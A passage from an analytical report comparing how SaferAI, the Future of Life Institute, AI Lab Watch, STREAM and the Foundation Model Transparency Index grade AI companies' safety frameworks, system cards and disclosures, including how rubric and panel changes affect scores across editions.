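The criterion carries about 2.3% of the total weight (⅓ × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25). If the scorer had given Amazon 10% on it instead of 25%, Amazon's overall score would have fallen by roughly a third of a point. The choice of criteria affects the score more here than how the scorer reads Amazon's text. Two of the three criteria for defining a tolerance require numbers, and no company got more than 10% on either. A company that described its limits perfectly, but only in words, would earn a third of the available marks.

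SaferAI produced 780 such scores, one for each of the 65 criteria at each of the twelve companies, with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. One researcher initially scored the first three parts and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the group revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Because only one person initially scored each criterion, SaferAI, unlike Wang and colleagues, can't report how often independent scorers agreed. Seeing the initial scores may also have biased the reviewers towards them.

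If a company updated its framework during the project, the researchers rescored the affected criteria and reviewed the other companies' scores. A company's score could therefore change because a competitor had published something new. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but it also means the researchers were still deciding what counted as 25% or 50% while they read the documents.

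Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will", but they don't set a fixed deduction. Companies phrase things in ways that no checklist covers, so the researchers left the size of the deduction to judgement and published their reasons in over 100,000 words.

That much detail also lets readers find minor errors that they couldn't have found from the final grades alone. Amazon got 90% for describing its security measures and 50% for proof that they work, which SaferAI combined into 74%. This is correct if the description carries 60% of the weight, as in the written assessment, but the results table lists its weight as 35%. The main results and the appendix also disagree on some totals. OpenAI's governance score is 35% in one and 39% in the other, though the overall ranking of the companies is the same in both.

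### Seven reviewers and no fixed weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety frameworks. The institute's staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence, but outside experts give the grades. At SaferAI, the people who wrote the criteria also did the scoring.

For the Summer 2026 edition, the staff compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Thirty-five of the indicators came from the previous edition. The domains include safety frameworks, risk assessment (which relies heavily on system cards) and current harms (which includes safety incidents and military use). The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent it that day to seven reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Reviewers graded only the domains that matched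 their expertise, so a domain can have fewer than seven reviewers.

The evidence is presented in grading sheets. One sheet, on tests for dangerous capabilities, defines the indicator, explains why it matters, lists relevant laws, and describes what each company has published. Under biological and chemical risks, the entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists nine kinds of test, while DeepSeek's entry is "Not Mentioned".

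Reviewers read these indicators, which the institute describes as "a collection of facts about the companies", and each gives every company one letter grade per domain instead of scoring each indicator. They decide for themselves how much each fact counts. The sheets include a grading scale with absolute standards, so that reviewers don't just grade companies against each other.

The Future of Life Institute left the weights open so that experts could emphasise what they considered most critical, though it admits that this is in tension with consistency between reviewers. A machine learning specialist may care most about how well a company tests its models, and a governance specialist about who can stop a release. Both may know something that fixed weights would not reflect. But without fixed weights, readers can't reconstruct the grade. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential,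 so a C might mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and the rest a D.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each a D- for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. xAI, which has published a framework, got a D. According to the institute, reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud some credit for having dedicated safety teams. SaferAI would not have graded them, because it includes only companies with frameworks. Both approaches are defensible, but a reader who sees a D- under "Safety Frameworks" would not guess that the company has no framework.

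The institute combines the reviewers' grades by a fixed rule, averaging them within each domain and then averaging the six domains. Safety frameworks, with four indicators, therefore count as much as information sharing, which has ten. One of those ten is whether the company answered the institute's survey, which covers topics such as whistleblower protection and outside testing. Five of the nine companies did. The survey fills gaps in the public record, but the indicator also rewards companies for cooperating with the grader.

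The institute's staff matched indicators to the EU's Code of Practice and to the state laws in California, New York and Illinois. This mapping could have given the sheets a much stricter rubric, but the institute says it is context and "does not prescribe grading thresholds or function as an official rubric". It wants reviewers to treat the law as one reference point among several. Reviewers might therefore follow the instructions and still disagree about whether compliance is good enough for a high grade or the least a company can do.

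The staff took the same approach to China, where companies make fewer voluntary commitments and the government issues many draft rules and recommended standards. The institute points out that it isn't obvious whether a company is more likely to follow its own promise or a draft law, so the sheets summarise the Chinese rules and let reviewers draw their own conclusions. With a fixed rule, the staff would have had to settle the question for everyone, and graders with mostly American and European examples in mind could easily have got it wrong.

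### One person's list

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) was the sole author of AI Lab Watch and one of the reviewers of the UK's 42 practices in 2023. He created the site because he worries that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and its criteria are actions companies could take to make this less likely. Many are about preparing for models that do not exist yet. For example, the security criteria include being ready to protect models from the world's most capable hacking organisations by the time AI greatly speeds up research.

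In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) announced in May that he had redone the content of AI Lab Watch from scratch. The scorecard gives each of seven companies a percentage in each category, and readers can click on a percentage to see the information behind it. He wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information.

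A reader asked why, in that case, the numbers were so prominent. Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would fail to convey real information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of a huge amount of prose. Another commenter asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody in the thread answered. The question is fair for all of these scorecards. A score of 50% means that a company earned half of the weighted points, but whether the company is half as safe as it should be depends on what the points were awarded for.

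According to AI Lab Watch's front page, Stein-Perlman weighted both the criteria and the categories by their current importance. The weights could therefore change as AI did. This suits a website that its author keeps up to date, since a measure that hardly matters for one generation of models may be vital for the next. But it makes scores harder to compare over time, because a company's score could rise or fall without any change in what the company does.

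Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, so its last criteria happen to predate every framework published since, including version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy from February 2026. Anyone with a saved copy could grade that version against criteria that Stein-Perlman could not have adjusted to fit it. They would have to accept weights that reflect what seemed important in September 2025, or change them and lose the advantage of using criteria set in advance.

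### Which choices were fixed, and when

The three scorecards are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's structure for its domain on frameworks, with SaferAI's four parts as the four indicators. SaferAI also supplied the evidence for that domain. For technical safety research, the institute drew on AI Lab Watch's records and added newer papers. The institute's reviewers did all the scoring, so the grades are separate judgements, but a mistake or omission in the shared evidence could affect more than one scorecard.

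SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute use the same four headings, but SaferAI gives its graders much less discretion. It makes each heading worth a quarter of the total and divides it into weighted criteria with checklists. A reviewer at the institute could base most of a company's framework grade on governance and barely consider the other three headings.

Whether the criteria came before a framework depends on the framework's version. SaferAI's source paper came out in the same month as seven companies' first frameworks. SaferAI also graded OpenAI's April 2025 version and Anthropic's May 2025 version, both published after the paper. Outsiders can tell when the paper's ideas were published, but not when SaferAI later turned them into checklists and weights. The Future of Life Institute's 35 older indicators were public in December 2025, two months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework.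 The institute's reviewers apparently decided how much each indicator mattered only after they had the evidence on that version, since nobody recorded an earlier decision.

In the table, "fixed" means the group published a rule or made a definite choice, and "open" means it left the matter to the grader. The table includes dates where the groups provide them.

| Choice | GovAI rubric, Alaga and colleagues | SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman |
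|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Fixed in September 2024: 21 under seven criteria | Fixed: 65 criteria from a February 2025 paper, with no date for the final list | Fixed by 3 June 2026: 37, of which 35 were public in December 2025 | Fixed by the author, who rebuilt the list in May 2025 |
| What earns each score | Mostly open: six letters with general descriptions | Partly fixed: a checklist for each criterion and seven described steps | Mostly open: a general scale and the reviewer's judgement | Mostly open: the author's judgement, shown as a percentage |
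| Weights | Open: none proposed | Fixed, with no date | Open within a domain, equal between domains | Fixed by the author, but tied to current importance |
| Evidence and cut-off | Open: public documents for a survey, confidential ones for an audit | Fixed: frameworks only, with a cut-off before Anthropic's version of February 2026 | Fixed: public material and company surveys up to 3 June 2026 | Partly fixed: public information, with updates until September 2025 |
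| Graders | Open: outside experts or auditors | Fixed: two scorers and two reviewers from the research team | Fixed: seven outside experts, each assigned to certain domains | Fixed: one person |
| Averaging | Mostly open: an average for each criterion in a survey, and no overall grade | Fixed: a weighted average, sometimes counting only the better of two routes | Fixed: the average of the reviewers, then of the six domains | Fixed: weighted criteria within weighted categories |

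## Are system cards graded against criteria fixed before release?

Graders have rarely judged a system card by criteria they set before its release. A detailed standard for cards has existed since August 2025, but its developers have published scores only for cards from earlier that year. Most other assessments come from people who chose their criteria after reading the card.

### Why cards are harder to grade in advance

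A new version of a framework usually covers much the same subjects as the old one, so a grader can write criteria for it months ahead. A system card describes a new model, and companies change their tests from one model to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking used harder tests for disallowed content because the company's models were getting close to full marks on the old ones. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that most scores in its earlier cards were not directly comparable with the new ones, because its policies, datasets and graders had changed. Epoch AI, a research group, found that models also quickly reach the top of the scale on standard question sets for biological risk. A criterion that names a test and a passing score may therefore be useless by the time the next card appears.

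Timing makes this worse because companies usually publish the card on the day they release the model, when journalists, users and competitors are forming opinions of it. A grader who wants people to notice their assessment has hours to read the card and little time to write a rubric.

SaferAI avoids the problem by scoring only frameworks, although it counted system cards in its 2024 ratings. Stelling and colleagues left cards out because they wanted to grade lasting commitments and be fair to small companies. Cards also differ in depth and detail, even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to assess consistently. Leaving them out probably affects the ranking. SaferAI puts Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch, which counted much more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

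### Do the results support the company's conclusion?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, started a second website in May 2025 called AI Safety Claims Analysis. It covered the part of a system card where a company argues that its model can't do anything too dangerous. He asked whether the company reported its results, whether it explained why they implied safety, and what results would have changed its mind. He also asked how hard the company had tried to bring out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, for instance by giving the model tools or several attempts.

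He concluded that the cards mostly did not support the companies' claims. OpenAI judged that its o3 model was close to being able to give novices meaningful help with biological weapons but could not yet do so. Yet o3 did well on all four biology tests in the card, and matched or beat human experts on three. OpenAI didn't explain why these results fell short of the threshold. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests on Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones had determined its conclusion. When it released the previous model, Anthropic had also described one set of biology questions as too easy to rule out danger, but it did not repeat this warning in the new card.

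Stein-Perlman found that small choices testers made in elicitation had large effects on scores. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its models on a set of research engineering tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model.

These criticisms are specific and easy to check, but Stein-Perlman chose them after reading the cards. He said his elicitation examples were cherry-picked because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. He also set no scale, so a reader can't tell how good an explanation had to be to satisfy him. His questions, such as "What result would have changed your mind?", would still work for later models' cards because they don't depend on any particular test.

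### STREAM

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned questions like these into a rubric in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. Its first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, how testers elicited the model's abilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the conclusions the company drew. No more than about 23 normally apply to one test because some are alternatives. For example, a card needs to describe human graders only if humans graded the test.

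Each criterion has a written minimum, worth half a point, and a further requirement for a full point. For the criterion on thresholds, the company must at least state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, it must name the scores, justify them, and disclose whether it set them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues think companies should set them before, but the criterion requires only that the company disclose the timing. A company that chose its threshold after seeing the result could therefore still earn the full point by admitting this. Another criterion gives half a point for describing evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion, and a full point for also stating whether it had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider.

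The standard measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a thorough account of a bad test could score full marks. McCaslin and colleagues count only what is in the card, so a human baseline from the benchmark's original paper earns nothing unless the company repeats it there. Companies can leave out hazardous details without penalty if they share them with an independent body that vouches for them in the card.

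Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most tests, two of the three independently scored every criterion, and then all three met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

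| Card | Criteria at least partly met, by test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one test of laboratory protocols, 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

When each criterion is scored by the card that did best on it, 16 of the 23 were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. No card even partly met the other seven. None of the cards included a sample question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned the company's conclusion.

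STREAM came out in August 2025, and the three cards date from April to June, so the criteria were set after the cards were released. The order matters despite the short gap. Its lead authors drafted STREAM partly by collecting shortcomings they had noticed in recent cards, so cards from that period were bound to do badly on some items. All three scorers had also helped to write it. OpenAI lost credit over its use of a virology test with one correct answer per question, though it could hardly have avoided this. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers later ran a harder version, on which o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference that could not be seen in OpenAI's card. Reed and colleagues use this to show why a company should disclose departures from a benchmark's standard method, but they note that the designers recommended the harder version only after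 OpenAI had published its card.

The finding on Gemini is better supported, because Stein-Perlman had also noticed the missing human scores, and whether a document includes a number depends very little on the reader's judgment. When Reed and colleagues added the scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

STREAM's criteria predate any system card published since August 2025, and companies have had time to read them, but nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for a 2026 card. Because STREAM covers only benchmarks, a score would reflect much more of the evidence for some companies than for others. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

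### Gradings of newer cards

The *AI Transparency Atlas*, from December 2025, covers more models but in less depth. Its rubric has eight sections and 23 subsections, with safety evaluations given 25% of the weight and critical risks 20%. An automated system used it to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. Providers lost the most points for missing information on deception, hallucinations and child safety. The rubric draws on the EU's AI Act and a transparency index from Stanford, but an analysis of five leading models' documentation also helped to shape it, so the criteria were not fixed before that documentation came out. Anyone could still freeze a system like this one before a launch and use it to grade the new card within minutes.

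In 2026, the Future of Life Institute used six indicators to grade nine companies on risk assessment. Three cover a company's own work: tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, and trials of how much a model helps people with harmful tasks. The others cover independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding flaws. The evidence comes from system cards, other public documents and a company survey. All six carried over from the previous edition, so they were public before any 2026 system card. However, reviewers chose their own weights after seeing the evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four companies failed.

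xAI's D- looks odd beside its 80% or so in the *Atlas*. The two gradings used different evidence from different dates, but they also measured different things. The *Atlas* rewards a company for publishing information on a subject. The Future of Life Institute asked its experts whether the testing was any good, and its report describes "gaping holes" in xAI's, including a lack of data on AI research skills.

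Outside testing is especially hard to judge from cards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies often mention outside testers only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. A Future of Life Institute evidence sheet records that the institute had to use its survey to find out that one of OpenAI's outside testers had two to three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5. Researchers also disagree on whether cards are improving. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites analyses that found a decline in the quality of reporting, while Reed and colleagues had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed. Scoring each year's cards with the same rubric could settle this, but no one has done it.

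### One card, three standards

A grader can assess a system card against an outside reporting standard, the company's own framework, or their own judgement at the time of grading. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026, shows how much the choice matters. Its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is about a page long and reports six multiple-choice benchmarks, five in biology and one in chemistry.

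About 20 of STREAM's criteria apply to these tests. The table sets out what a grader would probably find.

| STREAM group | What xAI reports | What xAI leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The skills the tests cover and, loosely, the threat | Scores that would indicate danger, a sample question |
| Test construction | The multiple-choice format | The number of questions, how their authors checked the answers |
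| Elicitation | The model version, and that results are from before safeguards | Prompts, tools and other methods |
| Results | Accuracy on each test | Margins of error, results under other conditions |
| Human baseline | Average human scores | Who the people were, the conditions they worked under |
| Conclusions | A comparison with other models, the filters it added, one caveat | What would have changed its conclusion, a forecast, the time it had to consider the results |

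xAI clearly earns at least half a point on five criteria and arguably does so on three more, those on the threat, the safeguards and the caveat. It gets nothing for the remaining 12. Two graders might disagree about the three arguable items, but both would call the reporting thin.

The same page probably passes under xAI's own framework. xAI shared evaluation results, as it had promised, and added filters for dangerous chemical and biological questions in response. It names no score in this section that would have counted as a failure, so a grader can't find a breach. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025.

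A careful reader on release day would also have noticed that xAI says Grok 4.20 does worse than humans on a test of genetic cloning problems, while its own table shows the model at 67% and the humans at 60%. The model matches or beats the human baseline on five of the six tests and falls short only at interpreting scientific figures. xAI tested only the single model for these abilities, although it also offers a version in which several copies work together. It also compares the model's 54% on the virology test with a human score of 22% without stating whether both took the same version of the test, the same problem Reed and colleagues had found with other cards.

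Neither the framework nor STREAM would necessarily have caught the cloning error, because STREAM has no criterion for whether the text agrees with the tables. This is the best argument for relying on a reader's judgement when the card is released. But readers may disagree about how much the error matters. One might conclude that xAI had understated a dangerous ability, and another that it had made a slip in a paragraph whose main point, that the model is broadly similar to its competitors, was still true. They could give very different grades without breaking any rule.

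The UK's AI Security Institute had been unable to verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so outsiders had only OpenAI's assurance that they worked. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that this might have been acceptable in 2023 but no longer was. That view is sensible, but OpenAI had no way to look up when the standard had changed.

Company frameworks work better as a standard when they contain a number, though the company can still dispute whether the number applies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a rule in xAI's August 2025 framework against releasing a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not cover coding models. Grok 4.20 scored 27% on a modified version of the test.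 Google had a similar dispute over an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for the older Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". Google told Gallagher that its tests of the older model still applied, then added that it had run more tests, which it did not publish with the update.

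### Missing and late cards

Fixed criteria are easiest to apply when a model is released without a card. xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed this out within a day, and Nolan (2025) reported it about a week after the launch in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The verdict required no interpretation, so a grader's opinion of xAI would not have changed it. xAI did publish a card later.

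The criterion must be about publication, though, not testing. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that xAI did nothing to assess safety and document the findings before release. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that it was false to claim the company had run no tests for dangerous abilities. Without a system card, outsiders couldn't tell who was right, but they could see that xAI had published nothing.

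Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro also broke a standard that was already public. The company released the model in late March 2025 and had not published a card by 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported on the delay. Critics could point to the promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024.

Even a yes-or-no criterion needs careful definitions. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day in March 2026, but published a system card only for Thinking. According to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, OpenAI has released its Pro models without cards since at least o3-pro. OpenAI might pass a criterion that requires "a card for each release" but would fail one that requires "a card for each model".

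Graders also need to define "on time". xAI states in its card for Grok 4.20 that the model was already available to the public. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), a newsletter, dates the launch of Grok 4.2 to about 19 February, which would make the card almost seven weeks late. If xAI regarded the February version as a trial, it could argue that the real release came later. A grader could prevent this argument by deciding beforehand that a model is released on the first day any member of the public can use it, and that the company must publish a card for that exact model the same day.

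## How have the rubrics changed from one edition to the next?

Scoring each year's documents with the same rubric would show whether companies are improving. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has come closest to this. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published it three times since 2023, each time scoring companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large AI model that others can build on.) The index measures how much companies disclose, from training data to risk tests, not how safe they are. Some indicators, such as whether a company publishes its risk thresholds, overlap with what graders look for in frameworks and system cards.

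The average score rose from 37 to 58 and then fell to 41. These scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the evidence they used in 2024 and the indicators in 2025, and the set of companies changed both times. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the university's announcement of the latest edition, still treated the fall as a decline in transparency.

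| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 100, of which 9 are unchanged |
| Companies or groups scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | The researchers | The companies | 7 companies, and the researchers for the other 6 |
| Initial agreement between two scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

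### The same indicators with new evidence

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the 2023 indicators and the standard for earning a point so that readers could compare the editions directly, but it changed another part of the rubric, the rules about evidence. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for what each company had published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit a report on each indicator, which could include information that had never been public.

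Under the new rule, information that companies first published through the index added 14.2 points to the average. Without it, the average would have been about 44, much closer to the previous year's 37. AI21 Labs was scored on the same model as before, Jurassic-2, and rose from 25 to 75. It published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. OpenAI was also scored on the same model as before, GPT-4, and gained one point.

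AI21's 50 points reflect real disclosure, because anyone can now read what the company submitted. But they don't show that AI21 would have published this information without a questionnaire, or that it would do so for its next model. Some of the points may come from information already online in 2023 that the researchers had missed. Bommasani and colleagues considered this a weakness of the original search.

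The change could lower scores too. In 2023 the researchers sometimes gave a point for a passage that the company hadn't thought relevant. In 2024 they assumed companies knew their own documents best, so a company that overlooked such a passage lost the point.

### The 2025 rewrite

Bommasani and colleagues said in 2024 that they might later split ambiguous indicators and raise the standard for those that most companies already met. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made much larger changes. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and only 9 were unchanged.

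Many of the changes made points harder to earn. Under the old rubric, a company could pass an indicator on capabilities by describing them in very general terms, such as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The standard for whether outsiders can reproduce a test used to be unclear, and a company now has to publish the code and prompts to pass that indicator.

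Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each type of training data, instead of every source. A company that doesn't know how much energy its cloud provider used can get the point by saying so and naming the provider. The researchers also added subjects that had become more important since 2023, such as synthetic data (training data generated by AI). They added questions about the companies themselves too, such as how they organise the staff who build their models.

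The researchers designed the indicators between January and March 2025, had outsiders review them, and contacted companies in late April. The indicators were therefore set before seven companies wrote their reports in May and June. Some of the other evidence predated the indicators, because models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 were already out, and the researchers had to rely on what those companies had published.

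The two scorers agreed more often in 2025, which could mean that the new indicators are clearer. But average scores also fell, and scorers have little to disagree about when a company discloses nothing, so the higher agreement may be partly due to companies disclosing less.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that editions are hard to compare and list four possible causes of the lower average: different indicators, different companies, different ways of reporting, and different disclosures about different models. They do not appear to have scored the 2024 reports on the 2025 indicators, which would have helped to separate these causes. Instead, they compared the scores of the nine companies included in both years and found that seven scored lower in 2025. They also compared what companies had written over the years on the nine unchanged indicators, but gave examples of the differences rather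 than an average score.

The examples are the best evidence that some companies became less open, because readers can see these changes without relying on any rubric. In 2024, AI21 disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI disclosed that its computing provider was Microsoft Azure. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Meta reported the type and number of chips it used in 2024, but only the type and total hours of use in 2025.

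### Separating the company from the rubric

When both the document and the rubric have changed, a grader can divide the change in a company's score into two parts:

score change = (new document − old document, both on the new rubric) + (new rubric − old rubric, both on the old document)

The first bracket measures the change in the company's document, and the second measures the change in the rubric. Calculating them requires one extra step, called bridge scoring, which is scoring the old document on the new rubric.

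Suppose a company's 2024 framework scored 60 on the 2024 rubric, and its 2025 framework scored 48 on a stricter 2025 rubric. It seems to have got worse by 12 points. The grader then scores the 2024 framework on the 2025 rubric, and it gets 40:

48 − 60 = (48 − 40) + (40 − 60) = 8 − 20 = −12

The company improved by 8 points, while the stricter rubric took away 20.

The grader could also do this the other way round, by scoring the new framework on the old rubric. Suppose it gets 63:

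48 − 60 = (63 − 60) + (48 − 63) = 3 − 15 = −12

The total is the same, but the company's improvement is now only 3 points. Both answers are correct. They could differ if, for example, the company had added a chapter on a subject that only the new rubric covers. A grader who publishes all four scores (60, 63, 40 and 48) lets readers see how much the answer depends on the choice of rubric.

Each method also has its own weakness. The new rubric is ex post for the old document, and its authors may have written it with that document's faults in mind, as happened with STREAM. An old document will probably score badly on such a rubric. The old rubric is ex ante for the new document, so its authors couldn't have tailored it to that document, but it may miss what has become important since.

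An average over several companies can also change because the set of companies changes. If two companies average 48 and a third joins them with 18, the average falls to 38, although neither of the original two has changed anything. The change in an average therefore has a third part:

change in average = change in documents + change in rubric + change in the set of companies

The first two parts cover only the companies graded in both editions. The third is whatever remains.

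### What the published scores allow

The index's published scores are enough to calculate the third part. The average fell by 17.2 points between 2024 and 2025, but by only 6.1 among the nine companies in both editions. The other 11.1 points, almost two-thirds of the fall, came from the change in companies. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5 in 2025.

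| Companies | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that also wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

(These figures use scores of 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta. Wan and colleagues also give 43 and 28 in one passage, but only the higher figures produce their published average.)

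The last row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, the largest drop. It had also switched from an open model, which anyone can download, to a closed one. The average for the seven companies that reported in the same way both times barely moved, even though the researchers had replaced most of the indicators. Some of these companies' scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which makes AI for businesses, gained 16, while Meta lost 29.

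Transparency may still have declined. Companies that keep filling in a long questionnaire are probably more open than those that stop. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025. That is a decline in cooperation regardless of the indicator scores, although the researchers also contacted more companies in 2025.

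In 2025, the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. To test whether the first group was simply more open, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that require a company to have published something anyone could find, such as its terms of use. The first group averaged 4.6 points out of 6, and the second averaged 3.5. The first group does seem to be more open, but this gap is much smaller than the gap in overall scores, so part of the overall gap probably comes from who wrote the report.

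Contact with the researchers also affected companies' scores. After seeing their initial 2025 scores, companies corrected or added information on an average of 19 indicators, which raised their scores by 9.7 points, more than the nine returning companies lost between editions. The researchers also gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM copied their format for almost every indicator. Some of IBM's 31 points may therefore reflect a better understanding of what the scorers wanted.

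The choice of companies had much less effect on the average score between the 2023 and 2024 editions. The average rose by 21 points across all companies and by 19 among the eight companies or groups scored in both years. Most of the rise must come from the new evidence rule and from real changes in what companies disclosed. These two causes are hard to separate because the rule led companies to disclose more.

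For 2025, nobody can yet separate the effects of changes in the documents from the effects of changes in the rubric. The 2024 reports are public, so another team could score the nine companies' reports on the new indicators, which would take 900 yes-or-no decisions. But the companies wrote those reports to answer different questions. For example, nobody asked AI21 in 2024 how it organised its staff, so it had no reason to describe this. If its 2024 report were rescored, it would get 0 on that indicator, and its 2025 answer would then look like an improvement. A fairer comparison would use only the 45 indicators that were unchanged or derived from old ones, though some of the old answers would still lack details that the new versions require.

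This problem is smaller for safety frameworks and system cards. Companies write those for their own purposes and not to answer a grader's questions, so if an old framework leaves something out, it is less likely to be because no grader asked about it.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute presents its index as a way to follow companies over time and says it has kept the indicators "largely stable". That describes the last two editions fairly, but the first index, in December 2024, used 42 indicators and the next used 33.

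| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |

DeepSeek joined the index in summer 2025, Alibaba Cloud that winter, and Mistral in summer 2026. In the latest edition, the nine companies' scores average 1.27 on the American grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0 and a D is 1.0. Without Mistral, which came last, the average would be 1.39. Adding Mistral therefore lowered the average by 0.12, which someone comparing editions could mistake for a decline among the eight companies already in the index.

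The panel has also changed, although David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have served on all four editions. Because each reviewer chooses their own weights, replacing one effectively changes the rubric, even if the indicators stay the same. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether these four reviewers saw the same trends as the full panel. The institute could publish the four reviewers' average for each edition without revealing anyone's individual grades.

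A small difference between panels can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in the latest edition, which the institute marks as a decline. Its score was 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.3. In a domain graded by five reviewers, one reviewer raising OpenAI from a C to a C+ would add 0.01 to its overall score (0.3 divided by five reviewers and six domains). Two such changes would have kept the C+. OpenAI may have got slightly worse, but the lower grade is weak evidence of that.

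The evidence available to reviewers can also change between editions. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not return the institute's survey, and its grade fell from a D to an F in the latest edition. xAI lost credit on one indicator for not answering, and reviewers had less information about it. This could explain some of the drop, although reviewers also criticised xAI for apparently having no substantial safety team.

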